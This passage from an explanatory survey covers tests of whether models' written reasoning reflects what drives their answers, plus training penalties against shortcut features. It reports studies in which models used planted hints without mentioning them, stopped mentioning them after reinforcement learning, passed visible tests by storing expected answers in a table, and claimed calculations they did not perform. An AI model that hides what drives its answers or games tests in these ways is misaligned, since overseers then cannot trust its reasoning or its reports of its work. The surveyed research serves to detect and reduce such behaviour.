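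A low causal importance score doesn't show that anything is wrong. Someone who knows the capital of France can write three sentences about French history before answering "Paris", and cutting those sentences won't change the answer. To see whether their puzzles also didn't need written reasoning, Yu and colleagues trained a second set of models to answer directly, without any. The direct models were about five points more accurate on average where both measures had ended below 0.15, but the models that wrote out their reasoning did 18 points better where either measure had ended high.

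So on the low-scoring tasks, the models did just as well without the reasoning they had learned to write. Better reasoning might still have helped, because the eight tasks in the supervised experiment came from this group, and accuracy on them rose considerably with enough worked solutions. A low score can therefore mean either that a problem needs no written reasoning or that the model hasn't learned to reason usefully about it.

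Larger models, too, often settle on an answer early. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B with a probe, a small classifier that predicts the final answer from the model's internal activity. The paper compared the probe with a monitor, another language model that read the reasoning so far and judged whether it had reached an answer. On MMLU, a broad exam that mostly tests recall, the probe could predict the answer long before the monitor could find one in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1's probe and monitor improved at nearly the same pace, which suggests R1 was still working out the answer as it wrote. The contrast between the two exams was smaller for GPT-OSS.

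The same pattern appears when researchers ask a model for an answer after every sentence of its reasoning. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, did this with Qwen3-4B and found that its answer changed on only 32% of queries. The model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. An overall figure like 32% mostly reflects the mix of tasks. Ignoring brief flips, the answer changed on 76.5% of math problems with numerical answers, 33% of multiple-choice questions, and 1.2% of tasks that required picking a software tool.

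Scalena and colleagues found that the probability of a model's final answer usually jumped within a single sentence of its reasoning. The jump came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning for Google's gemma-4-26B and after 43% to 68% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, depending on the dataset. These results exclude problems on which writing out the reasoning made little difference.

They then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to contest problems, changing each selected number by up to five. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the jump, 95% of the answers stayed the same, compared with 61% when they altered 20% of the numbers before it. The comparison isn't quite even, because in the second case they also removed everything after the jump, where the model might have caught the errors. Altering half the numbers after the jump still changed 28% of the answers, so the later text had some influence.

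Much of that later text is the model rechecking its work. Scalena and colleagues describe such steps as having little or no effect on the answer, but a check is useful because it sometimes finds a mistake, and when it finds none it should leave the answer alone. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realizations occurred almost only in responses where the probe also showed a large shift, so these steps at least were usually not just for show.

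### Planting a hint

Cutting the reasoning tests whether the model used what it wrote, but the model may also have used something it didn't write down. To test for this, researchers ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor favors option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably helped produce the answer, and the model should mention it in its written reasoning.

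In 2025, Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test whether models acknowledge hints that change their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%. Young tested 12 open models with the same six kinds of hint and collected 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%.

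DeepSeek-R1 was tested in both experiments and scored 74.8% in the second. Young gives three likely reasons for the difference: more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgment. The measured rate also depends heavily on the judge. For hints that cited a professor, a method that relied mainly on matching phrases counted 97.3% of the cases as acknowledged, while Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, counted 53.9%. Reasoning can mention the professor and then justify option C on other grounds. Percentages from different hint studies are therefore comparable only if the hints and the judges are the same.

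Models also acknowledged some types of hint more often than others. They acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own previous answer. Young also describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. The helpful hints are the greater concern here because they can make a model right for the wrong reason.

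Users who see only the final response learn even less. In a rough keyword count, Young found that the written reasoning mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time, but the final response did so only 28.6% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Hint tests can also help validate other measures of faithfulness. Jia, Benton and Easley compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%, so a good measure should rank Qwen3-8B higher. One of their measures compared the model's answer probabilities with and without access to its reasoning, much as causal importance does, and it ranked the DeepSeek model higher. A measure based on how sensitive the answer was to small changes in the reasoning ranked the two correctly. The comparison covered only two models, but it is a reason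 to use causal importance alongside other tests.

### Evidence from inside the model

In *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026), a simple probe could in some cases predict whether a model would call an external tool before the model had produced any reasoning. The researchers then shifted the model's internal activity in the direction associated with the opposite decision. This reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision. Because the researchers had caused the reversal themselves, that justification was clearly not the whole reason for the new decision.

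A probe alone would have been weaker evidence. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny model on arithmetic puzzles and found that probes could predict from its internal activity whether it would reach a correct solution. But pushing the activity in the "correct" direction did not consistently improve the solutions. A probe can therefore detect information that researchers may not be able to use to control a model's answers.

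Tracing a model's internal computation can also show whether it carried out the steps it wrote down. Anthropic found that when Claude needed the square root of 0.64, it internally computed the square root of 64, as its written reasoning said. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of it. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted number.

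This last example shows why high causal importance isn't enough. The answer may well depend on the invented steps, but those steps came from the hint. Low causal importance can mislead in the opposite way, since a model might do a calculation internally and then write an accurate account of it that the answer no longer needs. Tracing could in principle settle both cases, but it is far from routine. In 2025, Anthropic's method captured only a fraction of the computation, and a person needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words.

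### Faithful or only plausible

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes how reward models can favor plausible explanations over faithful ones, because they have no access to what caused the answer. A perfect step checker would have the same limitation, since it would reward a true statement whether or not the model used it. Such rewards can even make reasoning less faithful. If a judge marks down any solution that mentions a leaked answer, a model can keep its score by using the leaked answer without mentioning it.

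Rewarding only the answer doesn't ensure that the written reasoning shows what produced it. Young reports that when Anthropic's researchers used reinforcement learning in settings where models could exploit hints to earn reward, the models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

A better reward depends on how the model answers when the question changes. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) give a second model the first model's reasoning for one question and ask it to predict the first model's answer to an altered version, such as the same question without a hint. Training rewards reasoning that leads to correct predictions. When the reasoning leads to a wrong prediction, the first model rewrites it to state how the hint influenced the answer, then trains on the rewritten text.

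One question was whether it was morally unacceptable for a woman to eat the donut her husband was saving, and the user suggested that the answer was no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b answered no and argued that the offense was minor. After training, it still answered no, but wrote that it would normally answer yes and would adjust its response to match the user's view.

After this training, the second model detected 87% of influential hints on one dataset of logic problems, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. The gains were only about two points for general changes to a question. Training on hints did not help with those changes, and it did little for hints that argued against an answer instead of for one. The models had learned to report certain kinds of influence, which is useful, but they had not gained a general ability to explain themselves.

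Jia, Benton and Easley changed how the model learns from the reward without changing the reward itself. In the most consistent of their four methods, only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to updates to the model's weights, which discourages the model from learning to go straight from question to answer. They tested the methods on arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to follow the hints but rarely mentioned them. All four methods made it mention them much more often.

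They counted a mention whenever the hinted number appeared in the reasoning. This can overcount mentions, because a model that follows the hint may write that number only as its conclusion. They also changed the hint in either the question or the reasoning to see which version the answer followed. With ordinary training, the answer depended increasingly on the question. With three of the four methods, it depended on the reasoning about as much as on the question, or more.

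Making the written reasoning more faithful did not always improve the reasons behind the answer. In another experiment, models asked to repair faulty programs learned to pass the visible tests by storing the expected answers in a table. Three of the four methods made the models much more likely to reveal this in their reasoning, but the models kept doing it. Jia, Benton and Easley also trained a larger model on ordinary math problems and then gave it wrong hints. It followed the hints about as often with their method as without it, though the method would have given a reader a better chance of noticing the hint in the reasoning and rejecting the answer.

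## Penalizing reliance on irrelevant parts of the input

The pneumonia network produces no written reasoning, so developers can't reward good reasoning steps. But they can measure how much each part of an X-ray affects the network's output, and change the loss to discourage any effect from irrelevant parts.

### The gradient penalty

The method of Ross and colleagues needs a mask for at least some of the training examples. Training then minimizes

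loss = prediction error + λ Σ (A × g)²

where A is the mask's value for a feature (1 if the feature is irrelevant and 0 if not), g is the input gradient for that feature, and the sum runs over every feature of every example. For a classifier, g is the gradient of the logarithms of the class probabilities, added together. Ross and colleagues also keep the usual regularization term.

In the two-weight model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, a small rise in x₂ raises f by w₂ times as much, so the input gradient for x₂ is simply w₂. With a mask on the shortcut x₂, and the penalty averaged over the examples, the loss becomes

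average of (y − f)² + λw₂²

This is the same penalty that broke the tie between the two features earlier, so training ends at (1, 0) from any starting point and for any λ > 0. In that example, the designer had to penalize the shortcut's weight directly by adding λw₂², but a mask also works for large networks, where no single weight belongs to the shortcut.

The size of λ matters more when the shortcut carries information of its own, as the hospital did for pneumonia. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the best weight on x₂ without a penalty is a. The penalty reduces that weight to a/(1 + λ), so λ = 1 halves it and λ = 9 still leaves a tenth of it.

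Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the two terms of the loss are about equal. Developers usually choose such settings by accuracy on held-out data, but here that would favor λ = 0, because held-out data from the same source contain the same shortcut. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten did little harm, but with a far larger λ the labels had little effect on training and the network did no better than guessing.

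Their main experiment used MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, with a gray square added in a random corner of each image. In the training images, the square's shade indicated the digit, from 255 (white) for a 0 down to 30 (dark gray) for a 9. In the test images, the shade was random. A network trained and tested on the original digits scored 96%. With the squares, training accuracy rose to 99.6% and test accuracy fell to 55%. When the masks covered the squares, the penalty restored test accuracy to that of the network trained on the original digits.

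They got a similar result with a table that joined measurements of breast tumors to measurements of iris flowers, so that the flower measurements also revealed the label. Removing the flower measurements from the test data lowered the average accuracy of networks trained without the penalty from 92% to 81%, but barely changed the accuracy of networks trained with it.

Ross and colleagues prefer penalizing reliance on the gray squares to blacking them out, because experts' masks may be imprecise and a penalty leaves the masked features available if the labels strongly support using them. With a penalty, the developer also doesn't have to decide what to put in their place.

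### Satisfying the penalty without changing the reason

A gradient measures the effect of a very small change, and a model can depend on a feature without responding to small changes in it. Suppose x₂ is always 0 or 1 in the training data, and consider this small network:

f = 10 max(0, x₂ − 0.45) − 10 max(0, x₂ − 0.55)

Its output is 0 until x₂ reaches 0.45, climbs steeply to 1 at 0.55, and stays there. This slightly smoothed step function ignores x₁ completely. But it is flat at both 0 and 1, so the gradient is zero on every training example, which makes the penalty zero. The prediction error is also zero. The network therefore scores the same on these two terms as one that uses only the required reason, and raising λ doesn't change that.

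Ross and colleagues avoid a simpler version of this problem by penalizing the gradients of summed log probabilities. A classifier's probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1 as it becomes more confident, so a penalty on their gradients would shrink, whereas the summed logarithms keep their slope. But if the step is inside the network, the logarithms are flat too.

A gradient-based heatmap for such a network would also be misleading, because it would show no reliance on x₂. Ghitu and colleagues cite studies in which changes to an image too small to see greatly altered its attribution map while the prediction stayed the same. If attributions can change that easily while behavior stays the same, training can improve them without changing the model's behavior.

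The usual regularization term offers some protection, because a steep step needs large weights (10 in this example). This may be why the term mattered so much to the older methods in Ghitu and colleagues' tests. But shrinking every weight also weakens the model's response to the required reason.

### The largest gradient in a neighborhood

Ghitu and colleagues' solution is to penalize the largest gradient near each example instead of the gradient at the example itself:

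penalty = λ × max over ‖ξ‖ ≤ ε of ‖m × g(x + m × ξ)‖

Here m is the mask, g(·) lists the input gradients at a point, and ξ is a change to the input. Because the mask multiplies ξ, only the masked features vary. If ε is 0.5, the neighborhood of x₂ = 1 reaches down to 0.5, where the step function has a slope of 10, so the penalty is nonzero. If ε is 0.4, the neighborhood stops at 0.6 and the penalty is still zero. The neighborhood must therefore be wide enough to cover the gap between the shortcut's values. If the gradient stays below δ throughout the neighborhood, changing the shortcut by up to ε can change the output by at most δε.

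Finding the exact maximum is impractical for large networks, so the team tested three approximations. The first samples random changes and keeps the largest gradient it finds. The second searches for a large gradient step by step. Both can miss the maximum. The third passes ranges of values through the network to calculate a range that must contain every possible gradient. This gives a guaranteed upper limit, but the limit is often too high.

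The table shows accuracy on the worst-performing group of examples. In the film reviews, the team added "spielberg" to the start of every positive training review and "jonah" to the start of every negative one, then inserted one of the two words at random in each test review.

| Training | Digits with gray squares | Skin images with added squares | Skin-cancer photographs | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
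| No penalty | 22.4% | 48.4% | 51.7% | 0.1% |
| Ross's penalty | 85.4% | 68.3% | 63.0% | 64.7% |
| Ross's penalty and a limit on output changes | 88.1% | 70.1% | 70.9% | not tested |
| Largest gradient, random sampling | 88.9% | 69.5% | 78.2% | 74.0% |
| Largest gradient, search | 89.5% | 70.5% | 66.7% | 83.0% |
| Largest gradient, guaranteed limit | 94.7% | 78.1% | 71.5% | not tested |

On the skin-cancer photographs, random sampling also raised average accuracy across groups from 82.0% to 87.3%, whereas Ross's penalty had lowered it. The differences in the last two columns are uncertain because the standard deviation of scores across runs was nine points for the guaranteed version on the photographs and 12 points for the search version on film reviews.

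Ghitu and colleagues report that masks on 20% of the training examples were enough. The accuracy of the guaranteed version dropped quickly when they changed the number of layers in the network, so a developer might have to tune it again for each new design.

### Penalizing contributions

Another way around flat functions is to penalize how much a feature contributes to the output, whatever the slope. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, use contextual decomposition, which follows a chosen group of features through the network layer by layer and splits the output into two parts:

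output = β + γ

β is the contribution of the chosen group, and γ is everything else. In the two-weight model, the contribution of x₂ is w₂x₂. In the step function at x₂ = 1, the whole output comes from x₂, so a penalty on β would apply where the gradient penalty was zero. The added term in the loss is λ|β − target|, with a target of zero for a shortcut.

The group can contain several features, so the method can treat a combination differently from its parts. Rieger and colleagues gave each digit its own color in training and inverted the colors in the test. They penalized the contributions of single pixels, which can show color but not shape. Test accuracy rose from 0.2% to 31.0%, while Ross's penalty left it at 0.2%. Guessing would have scored 10%, so the network had begun to use shape but was far from reliable. On the digits with gray squares, where the shortcut occupied a specific part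 of the image, Ross's penalty did slightly better than Rieger's (99.0% against 97.2%).

They also tested the method on the skin-cancer photographs, where the colored patches appear beside harmless spots but never beside cancers. Software found the patches by detecting areas that differed from typical white skin, so nobody had to draw masks.

| Training | AUC, test images without patches | AUC, all test images |
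|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| No penalty, training images with patches removed | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Ross's penalty | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The first column is the better test, because the images in the second still include the patches, which reveal that a spot is harmless. The gain in the first column is small, and deleting the affected images achieved half of it. Ross's penalty is also at a disadvantage in this comparison, because it needed so much memory that Rieger and colleagues had to train on small batches at a low learning rate and couldn't try many settings.

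Gradient penalties more than double the memory required for training, because training has to calculate how the input gradients change with the weights. Pukdee and colleagues found that this took 2.5 times as long as calculating the ordinary prediction error. In *Right for Better Reasons*, Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021) replace input gradients with influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if its training data changed. They report that this corrected a classifier in considerably less time.

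The target for a feature's importance doesn't have to be zero. Using records of criminal defendants, Rieger and colleagues trained a network to predict who would reoffend while giving *more* importance to race and its interactions with other features. The share of non-reoffending defendants whom the network wrongly marked for prison fell from 47% to 39% for Black defendants and from 22% to 20% for white defendants. Hiding race from the network lowered the share only to 44% for Black defendants and didn't lower it for white defendants (23%). These figures don't show whether a court would be justified in using race this way.

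### How much labeled data a constraint can save

Pukdee and colleagues calculated how much a constraint on gradients could reduce the need for labels. They consider a linear model and an expert who knows the direction of the correct weights to within an angle τ. Without the constraint, the term in their error bound for the variety of allowed models is B/√n, where n is the number of labeled examples and B limits the size of the weights. With the constraint and very many features, it is close to

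B sin(τ)/√n

If τ is 0.1 radians (about six degrees), sin(τ) is about 0.1, and the term reaches the same value with a hundredth of the labels. This reduction assumes an expert who knows nearly everything about the weights except their overall size. A mask marks only which weights should be zero, so it would usually reduce the number of labels by less.

For two-layer networks, the theorem assumes that the gradient constraint holds almost everywhere, including between the training examples. The step function violates it between 0.45 and 0.55. If no data fall in that gap, checking more examples from the same source will not reveal the violation.

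Their experiments also suggest that the effect of a direct penalty may not carry over to new data. On new examples, two-layer networks trained with a direct penalty had gradients that matched the correct ones less well than those of networks trained with another method. This other method alternates between two models. One moves towards satisfying the constraint, and the other learns from the labels and from the first model's predictions on unlabeled data. The method also worked fairly well with rough constraints, such as a rule that "delicious" suggests a positive restaurant review.

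### Concept bottleneck models

Developers can design a model so that it has to use named reasons, instead of penalizing it for using the wrong ones. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines a concept bottleneck model as an encoder, which turns the input into a set of concepts, followed by a classifier, which turns the concepts into an answer. For pneumonia, the concepts might include cloudy patches and fluid around the lungs. Experts label the concepts in the training images. The classifier never receives the image, so it should have only the concepts to base its answer on.

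Irrelevant information can leak through the concept values. Suppose the encoder gives each concept a value between 0 and 1. When an X-ray shows cloudy patches, it gives that concept 0.9 if the image came from Mount Sinai and 0.8 if it came from the NIH. Rounded to yes or no, the values are always correct. But the classifier receives the unrounded values, so it can use them to identify the hospital and predict a higher risk of pneumonia for Mount Sinai patients.

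*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a test for such leaks. Starting with the concepts least related to the answer, it trains two simple classifiers to predict the answer, one from the concepts' true values and the other from the model's values. If the second classifier predicts better, the model's values contain information that the concepts don't. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) propose a measure of leakage based on information theory, which they tested mainly on artificial data.

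A low leakage score can be misleading, however, because a model can score low when its answer doesn't depend on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured how much more information the predicted concepts carried about the answer than the true concepts did. A standard concept bottleneck scored 0.052, and two more flexible designs scored 0.098 and 0.108. A fourth design scored only 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes other designs that deliberately add a bypass from the image to the classifier.

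Rounding the concepts to yes or no before the classifier receives them would stop the leak in the hospital example. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that do this, and explains that their accuracy is limited by the chosen set of concepts. If the set leaves out something that matters for the diagnosis, the classifier can't use it. Rounding also doesn't show how the encoder recognized the cloudy patches, which it might have inferred from the hospital, so developers would still need a dedicated test set for each concept.

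Some tools explain a finished model by adding concepts to it. *Hide and Seek* (2026) trained classifiers with increasingly strong shortcuts and checked whether the scores for real concepts fell as the classifiers relied on those concepts less. None of the three versions of one such tool, a post-hoc concept bottleneck, tracked this decline reliably on both datasets. The paper's own method did, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82.

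### Better heatmaps without better diagnoses

Explanation constraints are meant to improve a model's results on new data by moving its attributions to the relevant parts of the input. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested whether the two improvements occur together. They first trained networks to distinguish images with one cross from images with two, while a box in one corner of the training images revealed the answer. In this toy task, better attributions were associated with better results on new images.

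They then turned to chest X-rays. One task was to detect an enlarged heart in images from two sources. In training, 90% of the positive cases came from one source, and in the test 90% came from the other. The second task was to detect pneumonia, with the direction from which technicians took the X-ray as the shortcut, again reversed in the test. The team compared standard training with five methods:

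- training only on images with the pixels outside the relevant area shuffled
- penalizing any difference between the network's internal activity on the original and shuffled images
- training the network so that a second network can't tell from its internal activity which kind of image it received
- GradMask, which penalizes gradients of the difference between the scores for the two possible answers
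- Ross's penalty

Overlap in the table measures how well the most influential pixels matched the relevant area. It is the area the two share divided by the area they cover together, so 1 would be a perfect match.

| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled images | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
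| Matching internal activity | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Second network | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Ross's penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Viviano and colleagues found no clear relationship between heatmap overlap and AUC across all their X-ray runs. For pneumonia, GradMask gave the best heatmaps, but its diagnoses were no better than chance. Matching internal activity gave the best diagnoses, but its heatmaps were slightly worse than those from standard training. For enlarged hearts, training on shuffled images gave the best diagnoses but did not improve the heatmaps.

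They suggest that the masked networks may have learned features inside the relevant area that also respond to things outside it, and that some shortcuts may lie inside the area. The study used fairly small datasets and extreme shifts between training and test. The mask for the heart task was only a circle that hid the edges of the image, so overlap with it is weak evidence that a network used the heart. The pneumonia boxes were more specific, and the mismatch was larger there.

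These methods can also do harm when there is no shortcut to remove. When the data had no link between pneumonia and the X-ray's direction, standard training scored 0.76 and matching internal activity scored 0.60. Training only on shuffled images scored 0.50, the same as guessing. The two gradient penalties stayed at 0.75.

### Three kinds of shortcut

The most careful comparison so far is *Right for the Wrong Reasons? Evaluating Plausibility and Behavioral Change in Explanation-Guided Learning* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026). Its images show an item of clothing on a photographic background, and the task is to name the item. The researchers added one of three shortcuts:

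- a colored square in the upper-left corner
- a type of background that tends to go with the item
- a color cast, or tint, over the whole image

The shortcut matched the correct answer in 50%, 80% or 95% of training images, but in only 10% of images in the main test, which is the rate expected by chance with ten kinds of clothing.

They had an exact mask of each item and used it in four ways. The first method penalized attribution outside the item, and the second rewarded attribution maps that matched the item's outline. The third added copies of the training images that showed only the item on a plain background, with the correct label. The fourth hid the item in training images and trained the network to be unsure of the answer.

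Averaged over the settings, the attribution methods increased the share of attribution that fell on the item by up to 14 percentage points, but they raised accuracy on the main test by at most 1.6 points. Adding item-only images raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. Tests on the item alone and on the shortcut alone showed that adding these images also shifted the networks most reliably towards using the item. Hiding the item rarely helped.

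The color cast was the hardest to remove. Cutting out the item removes a corner square or an unrelated background, but a color cast also tints the item, so the network can still use it. An attribution penalty has the same weakness, because every influential pixel could lie on the item while the network used only the item's color. The item-only images helped less here, and the attribution penalties were more competitive, though their gains were still small and inconsistent.

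Dembinsky and colleagues compare the result to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less useful once people make it a target. The training penalized one kind of gradient map. Other gradient-based maps also improved, but tools that hide parts of an image or fit a simpler model to the network's outputs showed weaker and less consistent gains. In one case with a corner square, combining all four methods made the network more accurate and more reliant on the item, and the heatmaps highlighted the item more. Yet the heatmaps became worse at identifying which pixels would change the network's answer. They had apparently shifted towards the item more than the network's actual reliance had.

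Dembinsky and colleagues' average gain of 1.6 points is compatible with the large gains that Ghitu and colleagues reported. Ghitu and colleagues measured the worst-performing group, and their biggest gains came from correcting strong shortcuts in a definite place, such as an added square or word. Dembinsky and colleagues' average also included weak shortcuts, where there was little to correct, and shortcuts without a definite place. They penalized gradients only at the training examples, so their result doesn't show how well the neighborhood penalty would handle a background or a tint.

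They chose each λ by its accuracy on the main test, where the shortcut no longer worked. This makes the figures for every method optimistic, because a developer without such a test would have to choose λ some other way and might get lower accuracy.

If software can cut the shortcut out of the image, adding copies that show only the item looks like the better first choice. Developers should keep the original images in the training data too, because Viviano and colleagues' networks failed on ordinary pneumonia images after training only on altered ones. They should also expect to lose some accuracy on familiar data, where the shortcut still works.

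Masking can also encourage a model to use more of the evidence in an image. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, hide the parts that the model depends on most, such as a swan's head, and train it to recognize the swan from what remains. With one model, this raised accuracy by 5.7 points on ordinary photographs and by 18.0 points on ImageNet-R, a test set of images from a different distribution. The method needs no expert masks, but without them it can't distinguish a required reason from a shortcut.

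### Use with language models

Researchers have mostly applied attribution penalties to smaller language models. Ghitu and colleagues' film-review experiment used BERT, a model from 2018. *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (2026) adds the average squared attribution of suspicious words to a text classifier's loss. An optional second term makes the classifier's internal activity similar for the original text and an altered version. The attribution penalty was the essential term, and it worked best without the second term on the hardest changes of subject.

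With larger models, researchers have mainly used attributions in other ways. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) compares the parts of a question that influence a Llama model's answer with the parts that influence its explanation, then fine-tunes the model on preferences between explanations. The training aims to make the explanation match the actual reason for the answer, but that reason could still be a shortcut.

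*TAME* (2026) uses attributions to decide which words a model should learn from. It addresses emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. After ordinary fine-tuning, 8.6% of a Llama model's answers were misaligned. Leaving out the 40% of training words with the highest attribution scores reduced this to 0.4%, while leaving out a random 40% reduced it only to 8.0%. A Qwen model gave similar results. As in the clothing experiment, the benefit came from changing what the model learned from, and the attributions only helped choose the change.

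In *SWEET*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) edit a reasoning model's weights without further training. They compare the model's internal activity on a problem with its activity on an altered version, for example one with an irrelevant fact added. From 20 such pairs they estimate the patterns of activity that go with spurious reasoning, and the edit suppresses those patterns. Across five open models and five sets of problems, accuracy rose by an average of 11.8 points on altered problems and two points on the originals. The relative gap in accuracy between altered and original problems fell from 17.6% to 2.5%. The method needs no mask, which suits language, where the same word can be essential in one problem and irrelevant in another. But it needs pairs of problems in which someone knows that the change should not matter.

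## Training models to rely on causes

Masks work when someone can mark the parts of an input that should not matter. This is easy for a colored patch beside a mole, but hard for hospital records, which can contain thousands of diagnoses, drugs and procedures. Causal regularization tries to identify the irrelevant features by estimating which features cause the outcome. A feature causes an outcome if changing the feature in an experiment would change how often the outcome occurs. Most training data don't come from experiments and can't show on their own which features are causes, so each method below adds an assumption that nobody can check from the training data.

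### Penalizing features that are probably not causes

Bahadori, Chalupka and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Regularization*, minimize

loss = prediction error + λ Σ cᵢ|wᵢ|

where wᵢ is the weight of feature i and cᵢ is the estimated probability that feature i does not cause the outcome. A separate program, the causality detector, supplies these estimates. In the two-feature example, any weights that add up to 1 fit the training data perfectly, so the penalty decides between them. The table gives its size, before multiplying by λ, for two sets of estimates:

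| Weights (w₁, w₂) | c = (0.2, 0.8) | c = (0.6, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The first set of estimates correctly treats x₁ as the more likely cause, so the penalty selects it. The second set is wrong, so the penalty selects the shortcut. Estimates of (0.51, 0.49) would also give the shortcut all the weight, because a penalty on absolute values puts everything on the feature with the lower penalty. A version with squared weights, Σ cᵢwᵢ², gives (0.8, 0.2) with the first set of estimates and (0.4, 0.6) with the second. It never fully removes the shortcut, but wrong estimates never give the shortcut all the weight either.

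Bahadori's team proved a theorem about the squared version that shows how good the detector has to be. It concerns two uncorrelated features. The first causes the outcome, and the second is related to it only through an unrecorded common cause. Let b₁ and b₂ be their weights without a penalty, and let q be the detector's error, so that it gives the true cause a probability of 1 − q of being a cause and gives the other feature a probability of q. With unlimited data, the trained model gives the true cause the larger weight when

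(1 + λ(1 − q)) b₁ > (1 + λq) b₂

If the detector is perfect (q = 0), a large enough λ always achieves this. If it performs at chance (q = 0.5), the penalty does no better than the usual regularization term. When the shortcut starts with three times the weight of the cause, a perfect detector needs λ above 2, a detector with q = 0.2 needs λ above 10, and no λ is large enough for a detector with q = 0.25 or more.

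The detector is a neural network, and training it required examples of features already known to be causes or non-causes. Such examples are rare, so Bahadori and colleagues generated artificial ones from ten possible arrangements of a feature, an outcome and hidden variables. All ten follow the principle of independence of mechanisms, which says that the process determining how common a cause is has no connection with the process by which it produces its effect. For example, knowing how many people smoke should not help anyone work out how smoke damages the lungs. The detector's estimates are reliable only to the extent that this principle holds and the artificial data resemble real records.

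### The heart-failure study

The team tested the method on records from Sutter Health, an American health system, covering 3,884 patients who developed heart failure and 28,903 similar patients who did not. The features were counts of 17,081 medical codes in the 18 months before the diagnosis. The model with the causal penalty had an AUC of 0.829, the same as a model with an ordinary penalty, λ Σ |wᵢ|. A two-step method, which first discarded every code that the detector rated more likely a non-cause than a cause, had an AUC of 0.728. On a second task, predicting deaths in intensive care, the models with the causal and ordinary penalties both scored 0.977, and the two-step method scored 0.952.

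To compare the reasons, the researchers merged the 100 most influential codes from each heart-failure model into one list. A clinical expert, who didn't know which model the codes came from, scored each one as a cause (1 point), a possible cause (0.5) or not a cause (0). The codes from the model trained with the causal penalty had the highest average score. So the penalty gave the model more plausible reasons without reducing its accuracy, although this finding rests on one expert's opinion and on test patients from the same health system.

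The detector made serious mistakes. Diseased heart valves and morbid obesity can lead to heart failure, but it gave disorders of the aortic valve a 0.1% probability of being a cause, disorders of the mitral valve 0.03%, and morbid obesity 3%. The two-step method removed these codes. The penalty only discouraged the model from using them, and the model kept them because they predicted heart failure well. This helped here, but the model also kept edema, or swelling, a common sign of heart failure that the detector had correctly given a probability of only 0.3%. The model's largest weight went to an abnormal electrocardiogram, which the detector gave a 94% probability of being a cause, even though an electrocardiogram only records the condition of the heart.

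### Estimating a causal graph

Bhasker, Kolbinger and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-CaRe*, consider the features together instead of one at a time. They use an algorithm called fast causal inference, which tests whether two features are still related when others are held fixed, and builds a graph of possible causes from the results. From the graph they take a mask A, with Aⱼ = 1 if the graph accepts feature j as a predictor of the outcome and 0 if it doesn't. Training then adds the penalty

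λ × average of Σ (1 − Aⱼ) |xⱼ gⱼ|

where xⱼ is the feature's value, gⱼ is its input gradient, and the average runs over the patients. This is close to Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty, with an estimated graph in place of the expert. It shares the weakness that a model can depend on a feature whose gradient is zero at every training example.

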